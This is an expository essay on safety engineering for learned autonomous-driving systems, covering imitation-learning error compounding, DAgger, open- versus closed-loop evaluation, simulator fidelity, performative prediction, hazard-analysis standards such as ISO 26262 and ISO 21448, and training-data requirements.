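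Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured this at simulated junctions. When a driving model called garage planned from positions where the human driver had been, its plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2 to 3 percent of pictures. When garage drove on from its own positions, the figure was 12 percent. Turning the car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, but only when the car was turned to one particular side, which differed between models. Half a second of a wrong plan is enough to turn the car that far. Correcting the plans by a degree or two prevented about half of the failures. In one simulator, four models passed 87 to 91 percent of straight stretches but only 33 to 56 percent of equally long stretches with a turn. This fits the theory, since a car that drifts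 on a straight road usually steers back.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The expert drives first, and the developers train a model on the recording. Then the model drives, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation the model reached. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new model, let it drive, and repeat.

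"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tests a training method called DAgger in a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. DAgger lets the model drive, records what a human would do in the situations it reaches, and retrains the model with those examples added. When the model learned only from a human player's laps, more laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained hardly any recoveries. With DAgger and about one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

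The game put the kart back on the track after every fall, which nobody can do with a real car. DAgger requires the early models to drive even though they drive badly, and some of its most useful data come from situations close to an accident. A safety driver who takes the wheel early prevents the crash, but also keeps the model out of the situations where it most needs to be shown the right action. The expert can do some of the driving in early rounds, but the method only works if the expert's share shrinks towards zero.

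Developers can run DAgger in a simulator instead. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane but can't turn at junctions. The model drove in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives, while a program with access to the map computed the way back to the right path. On 433 test scenes, the model scored 0.77 out of 1 after training on recordings and 0.91 after the simulator training. However, the car still caused a front collision in about 15 scenes, as it had before. The program corrected only the car's path and gave no signal to slow down, so the model could not learn better braking.

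Training a driving model on invented mistakes seems to be a poor substitute for training it on its own mistakes. In *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the model to steer back. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without them, but it did no better on ordinary turns in any of three simulators.

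### Recorded drives and interactive simulation

In open-loop evaluation, testers give a model a recorded situation and score its plan for the next few seconds without carrying it out. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator carries out the first part of the plan, and the model plans again from the resulting situation.

The traditional open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between this error and closed-loop scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven published models. Perfect agreement would be −1, since smaller errors should go with better driving, and with only seven models a value of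 −0.36 could easily be chance. A model can score well on displacement error by predicting that the car will keep its current motion. Wang and colleagues cite a small network that was given only the car's speed and acceleration and still matched the best displacement errors on a standard data set. *Driving on Memory* (2026) also tested planners without cameras, and reports that a planner with cameras outperformed them by much more in closed-loop tests than in open-loop tests.

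NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks whether a plan would hit something or leave the road and how far it gets. For eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between its score and the closed-loop driving score. That is much better, but it is weak evidence that NAVSIM predicts crashes. The closed-loop score penalises slow driving, and NAVSIM's progress component correlated best with it, at 0.83. Its collision component reached only 0.45, partly because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 percent on it. Eight models is also a small sample, and the same model's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs.

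Open-loop results may be more informative about versions of the same model. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from the robotaxi company Waymo, found that closed-loop failures fell as a power law of training compute, much as open-loop errors did. But open-loop collision scores aren't reliable even for versions of the same model. *iPad* (2025) compared saved training stages of one model and found that better open-loop collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving, possibly because recorded traffic doesn't react to the car.

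For *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues collected 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real drives. On recorded turns, plans from four leading models succeeded 86 to 95 percent of the time under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same models passed 9 to 68 percent of turns under a more lenient rule.

| | NAVSIM score (open loop) | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
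|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| openpilot after DAgger | 88.5 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The two models with the lowest open-loop scores did best in AlpaSim, but they had also been trained in it, so part of their lead comes from that training.

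Training directly on an open-loop score can make driving worse. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, first trained a planner to imitate local drivers and then optimised its open-loop score, which rose from 0.698 to 0.809 over the two stages. Closed-loop success fell from 82.2 to 78.1 percent, and collisions rose from 4.4 to 12.2 percent. The car carries out only about the first half second of each plan before planning again. In that half second, the original planner aimed for 0.18 m/s above the car's current speed, and the retrained one aimed for 0.70 m/s above it. Yet making the start of human drives 1 m/s faster changed the open-loop score by less than 0.001. In closed loop, each plan starts from the speed that the previous one produced, so seven plans could add nearly 5 m/s in under four seconds if nothing corrected them.

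When Zhu and colleagues carried the car's speed and position forward from one plan to the next during training, success rose to 95.2 percent, even though the camera images were still recordings. Their test had only 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed there. Optimising the open-loop score did no such harm on NAVSIM's data. The result therefore shows that this harm can occur, but not how often.

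### How far to trust a simulator

The table also shows how much results differ between simulators. WA-JEPA passed 68 percent of turns in HUGSIM and 9 percent in AlpaSim. On average, models passed 64 percent of turns in the simulator their developers had used for training or reporting, and 36 percent in the other two. In Odyssey, changing only the controller, the program that turns a plan into steering and braking, halved the number of turns the retrained openpilot passed. If results differ this much between three simulators built from real drives, a good result in one of them is weak evidence of performance on the road.

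Simulated traffic is one source of error. HUGSIM adds vehicles to many scenes, and some of them steer at the car being tested. A replay of the recorded human drive scores 0.88 in scenes without added vehicles and 0.15 in scenes with them, because the replay can't swerve to avoid them. In AlpaSim, the other cars replay their recorded movements, so if the tested car correctly stops and then sets off a little late, a car behind may hit it where a real driver would have stopped.

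Zhu and colleagues moved a vehicle detector to a real car with five cameras. Its average precision, a score between 0 and 1 for finding objects, was 0.041 even with the correct camera calibration. Adjusting for the height, optics and frame rate of the new cameras raised it to 0.420 without retraining. Closed-loop results obtained with one set of cameras may therefore be a poor guide to how a car with different cameras will perform.

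### Delay, inertia and stored energy

Feng and colleagues point out that physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anything corrects it. Delay alone can do this. Suppose, as a simplification, that a car can shift sideways directly and that its controller overcorrects by a fifth. If $x_t$ is its distance from the middle of the lane at step $t$, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-1.2\,x_t\qquad\text{or, with one step of delay,}\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t-1.2\,x_{t-1}$$

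Without delay, a car that starts 10 centimetres to the right is 2 centimetres to the left after one step and less than half a centimetre off after two. With the delay, its next positions are 2, 14 and 12 centimetres to the left, then 5 and 19 to the right, and the swings keep growing. The delay causes these swings even if the model estimates the position perfectly in every picture, so a test on single pictures can't reveal the problem.

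Because of inertia, a correct decision takes effect gradually. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. Physical limits also make some plans impossible to carry out. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues passed the model's plans straight to AlpaSim's controller, and some plans required harder braking than the car could manage. The controller tried to reach the planned positions by steering instead, and the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) likewise warns that a plan can score well in open loop even if a controller can hardly follow it.

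A 1,500-kilogram car carries about 145 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 50 km/h and four times as much at 100 km/h. Switching off the software does not remove that energy, nor does it lower a load that a robot arm has raised. Because many physical actions, such as delivering a dose of insulin, can't be undone, Feng and colleagues treat the ability to recover from a failure as a separate requirement from the ability to avoid one.

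### Lenders and recommenders are in loops too

Information systems also change the world they measure. In the main example of *Performative Prediction* (2020), a bank expects an applicant to default and charges a high interest rate, which can itself make default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and recommendations shape what they like. If $D(h)$ is the distribution of cases that results from using model $h$, the loss that matters is

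$$\mathrm{PR}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(h)}[L(h(X),Y)]$$

which researchers call the performative risk. It has the same structure as the lane-keeping problem, since the model helps to determine the cases on which it will be right or wrong.

Suppose that 5 percent of a bank's borrowers would default anyway, and that each percentage point of predicted default adds 0.4 points to the actual rate. If the bank predicts 5 percent, 7 percent default. It retrains and predicts 7 percent, and 7.8 percent default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates settle at about 8.3 percent. The prediction is now accurate, and a test on new data would show no problem, although the bank's predictions cause 3.3 of the 8.3 points. If each predicted point added more than 1 point to the actual rate, each round of retraining would push defaults higher, in a pattern similar to that of the delayed steering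 corrections.

Lenders also have difficulty collecting evidence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies forecasters who can learn a predictor's effects only by using it, just as DAgger has to let the model drive to collect data. People may also respond strategically. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions customers who change their finances to improve their credit scores, and drivers might similarly learn to push in front of a robotaxi that always gives way.

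Information systems have feedback too, and speed doesn't cleanly separate them from physical systems. A recommender can respond to a click within seconds, and trading programs react faster than any car. But an exchange can suspend trading, and a video service can change its ranking before one bad recommendation does much damage. A lender has months between a prediction and a default to notice a pattern and change its terms. Slow loops can still do serious and lasting harm, because a lender can refund interest but can't always restore a home that a borrower has lost. In a car, a few seconds of feedback can turn a small error into a death before anyone has time to study the data.

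One advantage of physical systems is that their feedback loops are easier to recognise and model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes between learning to predict people and steering them towards what the model predicts. For a lender, steering is often an unnoticed side effect, but a car is meant to change its own position, so its developers know that the loop exists. They can also calculate where a steering command will take the car far better than a bank can calculate how a borrower will respond to a rate.

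### Which tests are still worth running

Recorded data are still useful for rejecting bad models. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest open-loop error of the five tested also drove worst in closed loop, although the better models ranked differently in the two tests. Tests on recorded data are cheap and endanger nobody, so it makes sense to run them first, but a good result only justifies moving on to the next test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators rather than final evidence.

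Cao and colleagues propose a compromise called pseudo-simulation. The model plans from a real picture, then plans again from pre-generated artificial pictures of the scene, taken from various points around where the human driver was four seconds later. The points nearest to where the first plan ended count most towards the score. This score explained 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop scores across the 83 planners, compared with 70 percent for the best open-loop score. But ten of the 83 only continue the car's current motion, and a test can separate those from good planners without ranking the good ones correctly. NAVSIM's second version uses pseudo-simulation. It gave four of the models in *LaWanle* between 89 and 92 points, close to the human's 94.5, although they failed many of the turns.

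Closed-loop simulation is necessary before anyone puts a model in a real car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in a simulator where other road users react. Because simulators disagree so much, two would be better than one. Developers should also report results for each manoeuvre, since an average over whole routes can hide failed turns. Runs have to be long enough for errors to build up. *NAVSIM* (2024) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores agreed better when closed-loop runs lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, as expected if errors compound.

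Only physical trials test the real car, with its delays, brakes and cameras. Cao and colleagues describe real driving as reliable feedback but costly, risky and impossible to reproduce exactly. Developers can limit the risk by starting slowly on a closed track with dummies, then adding speed, traffic and eventually public roads with a safety driver. At 10 km/h a car has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, so early mistakes do less damage. But it also travels only 28 centimetres during a tenth of a second's delay, compared with 1.4 metres at 50 km/h, so passing the slow trials doesn't show that the car will be stable at speed. Before each stage, developers can write down what the simulator predicts, such as the stopping distance and the path through a turn. If the car doesn't match those predictions, the simulator's other results are in doubt too, and the car shouldn't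 go faster until the developers know why. Even a long series of trials will contain too few rare events to establish a death rate, but it can show whether the simulator is accurate enough to estimate one.

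## Which methods of hazard analysis still work when a component is learned?

Road tests can't show that fatal crashes are rare enough, so developers also have to argue from the design of the car. Safety engineers normally begin with hazard analysis. They identify the dangerous states of a system, rate each one, choose a level of rigour based on the rating, derive requirements for the parts and verify that the finished parts meet them.

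An automatic emergency brake illustrates the whole sequence. A program processes camera pictures and radar echoes and applies the brakes if a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Rueß and Burton (2022) use the same example in *Safe AI* and note that braking at the wrong moment can itself cause severe harm. The system therefore has at least two hazards. The car may fail to slow down for a pedestrian in its path, or it may brake hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

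ISO 26262 is the main standard for functional safety, or protection against malfunctions, in road vehicles. It rates a hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm. The second rating, exposure, runs from 1 to 4 and the other two from 1 to 3. The standard uses a table to turn the ratings into a safety level, which gives the same result as adding them up. A total of 10 leads to level D, the strictest, 9 to C, 8 to B and 7 to A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

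Engineers might rate unwanted braking 3 for severity, 3 for exposure and 3 for difficulty of control, since the lorry driver has almost no time to react. Those ratings give level C. They might rate a missed pedestrian 3 for severity and 4 for exposure, but only 1 for difficulty of control, because an attentive driver would normally brake. That gives level B. In a driverless car nobody can step in, so the control rating for the missed pedestrian rises to 3 and the same classifier needs level D.

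Each hazard leads to a safety goal, such as "no hard braking unless a collision is imminent", and the requirements derived from that goal inherit its level. The level determines which techniques the standard recommends. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives the example of error handling, for which the standard highly recommends graceful degradation (carrying on with reduced functions) at levels C and D, and independent parallel redundancy only at D. Engineers then test single units, the combined software and finally the car, each against the requirements written at the same level of detail. They call this pairing of design and test stages the V-model.

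### Three analyses of an emergency brake

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and list how each part can fail, what the system would then do and what would limit the damage.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the car | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Picture freezes | Brakes respond to an old scene | Check that successive pictures differ |
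| Radar | No signal | Distance unknown | Warn the driver and switch the function off |
| Brake valve | Sticks | Little or no braking | Second brake circuit |
| Classifier | Labels a pedestrian as a lamp post | No braking | Radar reports an obstacle anyway |

This method is thorough at finding the effects of single failures but poor at finding combinations of failures. To build a fault tree, engineers work in the opposite direction, from an accident, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", back to its causes. The accident happens if the valve sticks or if the pedestrian goes undetected, which requires both the camera and the radar to miss her.

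A fault tree can also produce a probability. Suppose a car's camera system misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and so does its radar. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss one pedestrian in a million. But if the car encounters 1 percent of pedestrians in heavy spray, where each sensor misses 5 percent, both sensors miss about 25 pedestrians in a million, even if each sensor's overall miss rate is still one in 1,000. The tree gives the right probability only if the analyst has included spray as a shared cause of misses.

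System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, starts from control rather than from failures. Engineers draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, look for commands that would be unsafe, and then work out why a controller might give them. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists Leveson's four types of control error. For the emergency brake, they could be:

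- The program gives no brake command although a pedestrian is in the car's path.
- It brakes for the shadow of a bridge while a lorry is close behind.
- It brakes too late for the car to stop.
- It releases the brakes before the car has stopped, because the pedestrian is now too close to appear in the picture.

The last error can occur even when every part works. The camera shows what is in its field of view, the classifier correctly finds no pedestrian there, and the valve opens on command. FMEA would probably miss this error, since no part has failed. In STPA, engineers examine the controller's model of the situation, which here equates "no pedestrian in the picture" with "no pedestrian". The driver is also a controller, and she may wrongly believe that the car will brake for anything.

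### Where the sequence breaks down

Verification needs a specification, and nobody can write a complete one for recognising a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues argue that people define such categories partly by example, so rules can capture them only in part. A partial rule, such as that pedestrians are always under nine feet tall, can still help developers filter out some false detections. Training can't replace verification, because it only fits the model to its examples.

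The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes a related difficulty with AI in safety functions. In ordinary software, engineers usually give each hazard its own safeguard and test the safeguards separately, but they can't separate the safeguards in a neural network. Adding pictures of wheelchair users to the training set may improve the detection of wheelchair users and worsen that of cyclists, so engineers have to repeat every test after every change.

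The errors of a learned component also don't fit the usual division of failures into random and systematic. Random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, happen at measurable rates, and a spare chip helps. Systematic failures come from a mistake in the design or the process, and only changing the design or process removes them. A trained network's mistakes are usually systematic, because the same picture produces the same label every time, and a second copy of the network would make the same mistakes. They look random only because nobody knows in advance which pictures the network will mislabel. TR 5469 observes that such models are often deterministic although their output seems probabilistic.

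An engineer who enters a pedestrian classifier's miss rate of one in 1,000 into a fault tree is treating its misses like random hardware failures. But that rate holds only for the mix of pedestrians in the test. If the classifier cannot recognise people in carnival costumes, every car in the fleet will have the same fault at once on carnival day.

Finally, a system can cause a death without malfunctioning. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Dobbe recounts that US accident investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing lorry, and that the car let its driver stop paying attention for long periods. Neither is a malfunction, but ISO 26262 defines a hazard as something caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues recommended broadening that definition to include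 dangerous interactions between drivers and working systems.

Of FMEA, fault trees and STPA, STPA is the least affected by learned components. Salay and colleagues think failure analysis can stay as it is, because a learned component, like most software, fails by giving a wrong output. That is true, but an FMEA entry that reads "classifier gives wrong output" doesn't help engineers predict when it will happen. TR 5469 makes FMEA more useful by applying it to the training process, where failures include biased or missing data. Fault trees still show how failures combine, but much of their probability calculation no longer works. With STPA, engineers can plan for a missed pedestrian without knowing why the network missed her, but for the same reason they can't use it to estimate how often that will happen.

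### How much of ISO 26262 applies to machine learning?

The software part of ISO 26262 specifies 75 development techniques. Salay and colleagues assessed them in 2017, focusing on the 34 that concern single units of software. About 40 percent of these 34 did not apply to learned components. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained model. Some techniques needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers examine a program step by step. Those that worked unchanged mostly treat software as a black box, such as testing values at the edges of the permitted range. Fault injection also worked, because testers can break connections in a network and observe the effect. However, most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over belonged to the lower integrity levels, where the risk is lower.

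A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), reviewed every requirement in the software part and proposed new ones where it found gaps. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) summarises Salay's 2018 work more favourably, saying that most of the 34 methods could apply and seven would need adapting. But both counts measure only how much of a checklist developers can complete. For example, Putzer and Wozniak list initialising variables as a method that carries over. It is good practice in the code that runs a network, but it does not affect whether the network recognises a pedestrian.

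In their 2017 count, Salay and colleagues also assumed that developers would use learning only inside single components and connect these with ordinary code. They advised against end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Any internal structure in such a network emerges from training and may change when developers retrain it, so there are no stable parts to analyse. However, *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports from an industry panel that developers are moving towards end-to-end designs, which need more testing after development because they are harder to interpret. The panel still considered hazard analysis and failure mode assessment highly relevant, provided that engineers extend them to cover data, probabilistic behaviour and changes in performance over time. But an FMEA of an end-to-end car may have only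 one row for everything between the camera and the steering wheel.

### What newer standards add

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards like the one in Florida. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in what a system can do even when no part is broken, such as the Florida system's inability to identify crossing lorries. A triggering condition is a feature of the driving situation that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, in this case a lorry crossing the road. Adee, in a thesis on automated driving, notes that the standard refers engineers to FMEA and fault trees for this analysis too. They can now put "low sun" or "heavy spray" in a fault tree as well as "camera defective".

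The forerunner of this standard (ISO, 2019) includes an example of how to set an acceptable rate of false alarms for emergency brakes. The rate matters because the system makes so many decisions. If it checks ten pictures a second and wrongly brakes for one in a million, it will do so about once every 28 hours of driving. Developers can require several detections in a row before the car brakes, but each additional picture delays braking by a tenth of a second when there really is a pedestrian.

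ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains that developers who follow ISO 21448 have to show that the car is safe in known situations and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown dangerous ones. The second is harder to show, but a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of the chance of meeting a new kind of triggering condition. If a fleet has driven a million miles and 20 kinds have each turned up exactly once, the chance that the next mile brings a new kind is about 20 in a million. The estimate assumes that the fleet stays on similar roads and that somebody notices each triggering condition. It doesn't measure how dangerous the next new kind will be.

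*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) compares standards against five limitations of neural networks and finds that ISO 26262 covers none of them, while ISO 21448 covers several, including poor generalisation and lack of robustness. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adds requirements for AI components, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers should use it together with the other two.

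TR 5469, which is not specific to cars, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. For class II, developers can close the gaps in those standards with additional methods. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. The report also distinguishes levels of use, illustrated here with examples for the emergency brake.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
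|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make automatic decisions | Classifier that triggers braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot make automatic decisions | Network that detects dirt on the camera |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | Tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | Learned cruise control that keeps a longer gap, so the brake is needed less often |
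| D | Outside the safety function and kept separate from it | Voice assistant |

Class III technology is acceptable only at level D, so whether developers may use a particular network to trigger braking depends on whether it is class II or class III. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into one of these two classes, but its definitions contain no measurable threshold between them. Developers have to argue that their additional methods are good enough, and an assessor has to decide whether to accept the argument.

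A technical report contains no binding requirements, so ISO and IEC, which issued this one, are preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, describes requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and for AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

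None of these documents gives a failure rate that a learned component must achieve. A project that China's standards authority approved in 2026 is supposed to set one for cars. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state media report, Chinese and American experts lead the project jointly, with others from Germany, France and Japan. Li Bo of China's automotive standards institute gave a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, and the project will divide this limit among AI subsystems and scenarios.

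Unlike the targets in aviation, this limit can be tested. By the rule of three, developers need 30,000 hours without a failure, which 100 cars could drive in under two weeks. But the limit means little until somebody defines a failure. At 25 miles an hour, it allows one failure every 250,000 miles. If every failure caused a crash, the car's crash rate would be about twice the rate of reported crashes for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's figures. So the limit is reasonable only for milder failures that something else usually catches.

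Dividing the limit among subsystems is mathematically sound. If perception, prediction and planning each fail at most once in 30,000 hours, the total stays within the limit of one failure in 10,000 hours, even if their failures are related. Dividing the limit among scenarios needs more care because it can permit a high failure rate in a rare scenario. If fog makes up 1 percent of driving and is allotted half of the permitted failures, the car may fail once every 200 hours in fog. Neither division covers accidents in which every subsystem meets its target, such as the one in which the brake releases too early.

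### Changing the engineering process

The National Academies want engineers to keep the V-model but change what they do at each stage. Engineers would begin with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in rain, and set an accuracy target for each learned component in each scenario. The target depends partly on what it would cost to handle the component's mistakes elsewhere in the car. Separate targets keep training from improving accuracy in common scenarios at the expense of rare ones.

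Each component would also have to output a calibrated estimate of its uncertainty. If the software gives a 99 percent probability that a pedestrian is heading for one doorway rather than another, it should be right 99 percent of the time. The car can then respond to uncertainty, for example by slowing down and taking more pictures as it approaches an object it cannot identify from 100 metres away.

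A separate team would collect its own data, test every scenario, and check whether the model has learned shortcuts. The Academies describe a system that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Testers can find such shortcuts by changing the background and seeing whether the label changes.

Two further components would warn of situations the car was not prepared for. A novelty detector flags objects unlike anything in the training data, and another detector flags when the car leaves its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for. Both can make mistakes. Testers can evaluate a novelty detector only on novelties they already have, and the Academies acknowledge that nobody can check before release whether future ones will be similar. They therefore call for a continuing process in which developers collect the novelties that cars encounter and retrain the models, which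 means hazard analysis continues after release.

The Academies present this as a promising approach that researchers are still exploring. Its weakest point seems to be the catalogue, which is supposed to be exhaustive even though the Academies also describe the road as an open world where new things will always appear. They suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. But the teams may all overlook the same scenario, just as independently written programs often fail on the same inputs.

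### Is safety a property of the model or of the whole system?

Leveson and Dobbe object to starting a hazard analysis from the model. Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that people mistake a model's reliability for safety. Following Leveson, he holds that safety arises from how technology, people and institutions work together, so nobody can build it into a model alone. An analysis of an emergency brake should therefore include the driver, the wording of the car's advertisements and the regulator who approves the car.

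Suppose an emergency brake fails to brake for one pedestrian in 100, and the driver brakes in time for 90 percent of those. The car then hits one pedestrian in 1,000. The manufacturer improves the brake so that it fails for only one in 300. If drivers come to rely on it and brake in time for only 60 percent of those, the car hits one pedestrian in 750. The car is now more dangerous, but a test of the classifier alone would show only the improvement.

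The system view also applies to information systems. Dobbe uses it to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He argues that including the effects of a false accusation on a family in the analysis would have led to constraints that ruled out unjustified accusations.

Component-level approaches try to measure or prove what a particular part does. Rueß and Burton, who also stress the wider system, express the requirement for an emergency brake as

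$$EB(S)\subseteq S$$

where $S$ is a set of safe states and $EB(S)$ contains the states that emergency braking leads to from there. In words, braking from a safe state must never lead to an unsafe one. For a car approaching a stationary pedestrian, $S$ could contain every combination of speed $v$ and distance $d$ with

$$d\ge v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $t$ is the delay before the brakes act and $a$ is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of a tenth of a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the distance is about 15 metres. Engineers can prove that a car which starts braking at that distance will stop in time, as long as the brakes and the road surface perform as assumed.

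The proof takes $d$ as given, but the car has to get it from its sensors. If the classifier misses the pedestrian, the program calculates the distance to whatever is behind her. Proofs about perception itself are much weaker. According to the National Academies, existing methods can guarantee that a label stays the same under certain small changes to the picture, but they do not scale to large networks. Such a guarantee also does not show that the original label was correct.

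STPA can show that the car must detect pedestrians at least 15 metres away, but not whether it does. Dobbe wants Tesla either to make sure that its system can detect predictable obstacles such as crossing lorries, or to restrict it to situations where its errors can't create a hazard. Both options require somebody to measure how well the system detects things. His criticism is therefore stronger against developers who treat a low error rate as proof of safety than against those who measure error rates to check whether the system meets a requirement from the system analysis.

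In practice, engineers have to alternate between analysing hazards and changing the design. Suppose tests show that in fog the classifier reliably detects pedestrians only from 10 metres. With the same brakes, the car can stop in that distance from about 40 km/h, so the engineers could limit it to that speed in fog. But other drivers may not expect a car to go that slowly on a main road, and one of them might hit it from behind. The engineers then have to rate this new hazard, which exists even if the classifier works correctly.

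## Can data-quality methods specify what a physical system must do?

A hazard analysis can produce a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian from at least 15 metres away". In ordinary software, a programmer would write code to meet it. Developers of a classifier can't write the requirement into the model, so they express it largely through the pictures and labels they train the model on. Organisations that run information systems have managed data for decades, and some of their methods are useful here.

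A mail-order company's database schema defines which fields a customer record has and what they may contain, so nobody can enter a postcode as a date of birth. Completeness checks count the empty fields, and accuracy checks compare a sample of records with what customers report. Versioning preserves earlier states of the customer table. Lineage tracking shows where each value came from and which programs have changed it. Drift statistics compare this month's orders with last month's, because a sudden jump often means a data feed has broken.

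A company can count the addresses missing from its customer records because it knows who its customers are. Nobody has a list of the street scenes a self-driving car will encounter, so developers can't count the ones missing from their data.

### When the data set is the specification

Data can be well-formed and still dangerous, even without machine learning. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (SCSC, 2025) describes how Korean Air Flight 801 crashed into a hill on Guam in 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. An airport system used a terrain database to warn controllers about aircraft flying too low. It covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, but to reduce false alarms, new software had suppressed all warnings within 54 nautical miles, leaving warnings active in less than 4 percent of the area. A schema check would have accepted the 54 because it is a valid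 distance in the right field. According to the guidance, crew mistakes were the probable causes of the crash, and the suppressed warnings, fatigue and inadequate crew training contributed.

In machine learning, the training data determine much of how a system behaves. If every stop sign in the training set is clean and photographed in daylight, the developers have in effect specified a detector for clean signs in daylight, whatever they wrote in the requirements. Gaps in the data are therefore also gaps in the specification, so finding them becomes safety work.

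Developers can't close every gap in the data, because the road is an open world. SCSC points out that recordings may never include the most dangerous situations, partly because engineers have worked to make them rare, and that staging them can be too dangerous or expensive. Developers can add artificial examples, but SCSC warns that too many rare events can make a model perform worse in ordinary conditions.

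"Completeness" has two meanings. SCSC defines it as having "nothing missing or lost", which suits a map of railway signals. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) also requires the data to cover the situations the system is meant to handle, including the dangerous ones. By that definition, a data set without night-time pictures is incomplete if the car will drive at night, even if every picture is perfectly labelled.

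The older meaning is easier to test. One sample requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues is that a dataset contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails. A fully annotated set of 11,000 passes, even if every image shows an empty motorway. The requirement is useful for catching unfinished work, but other requirements must cover what the images show.

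### From hazards to data requirements

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) sets out how to derive safety requirements for AI systems in cars. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. The engineers of the whole vehicle still analyze the hazards, and they pass safety requirements to the team that develops the AI system.

That team first defines the input space, which is everything the system may receive. Hawkins (2025) divides this space into two parts in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by the British standards body BSI. The semantic part describes the world in front of the camera, and he takes its structure from the operational design domain, the conditions the car is designed for. The syntactic part describes the data, such as the size and resolution of the images.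 An ordinary schema covers the syntactic part well but captures hardly any of the semantic part.

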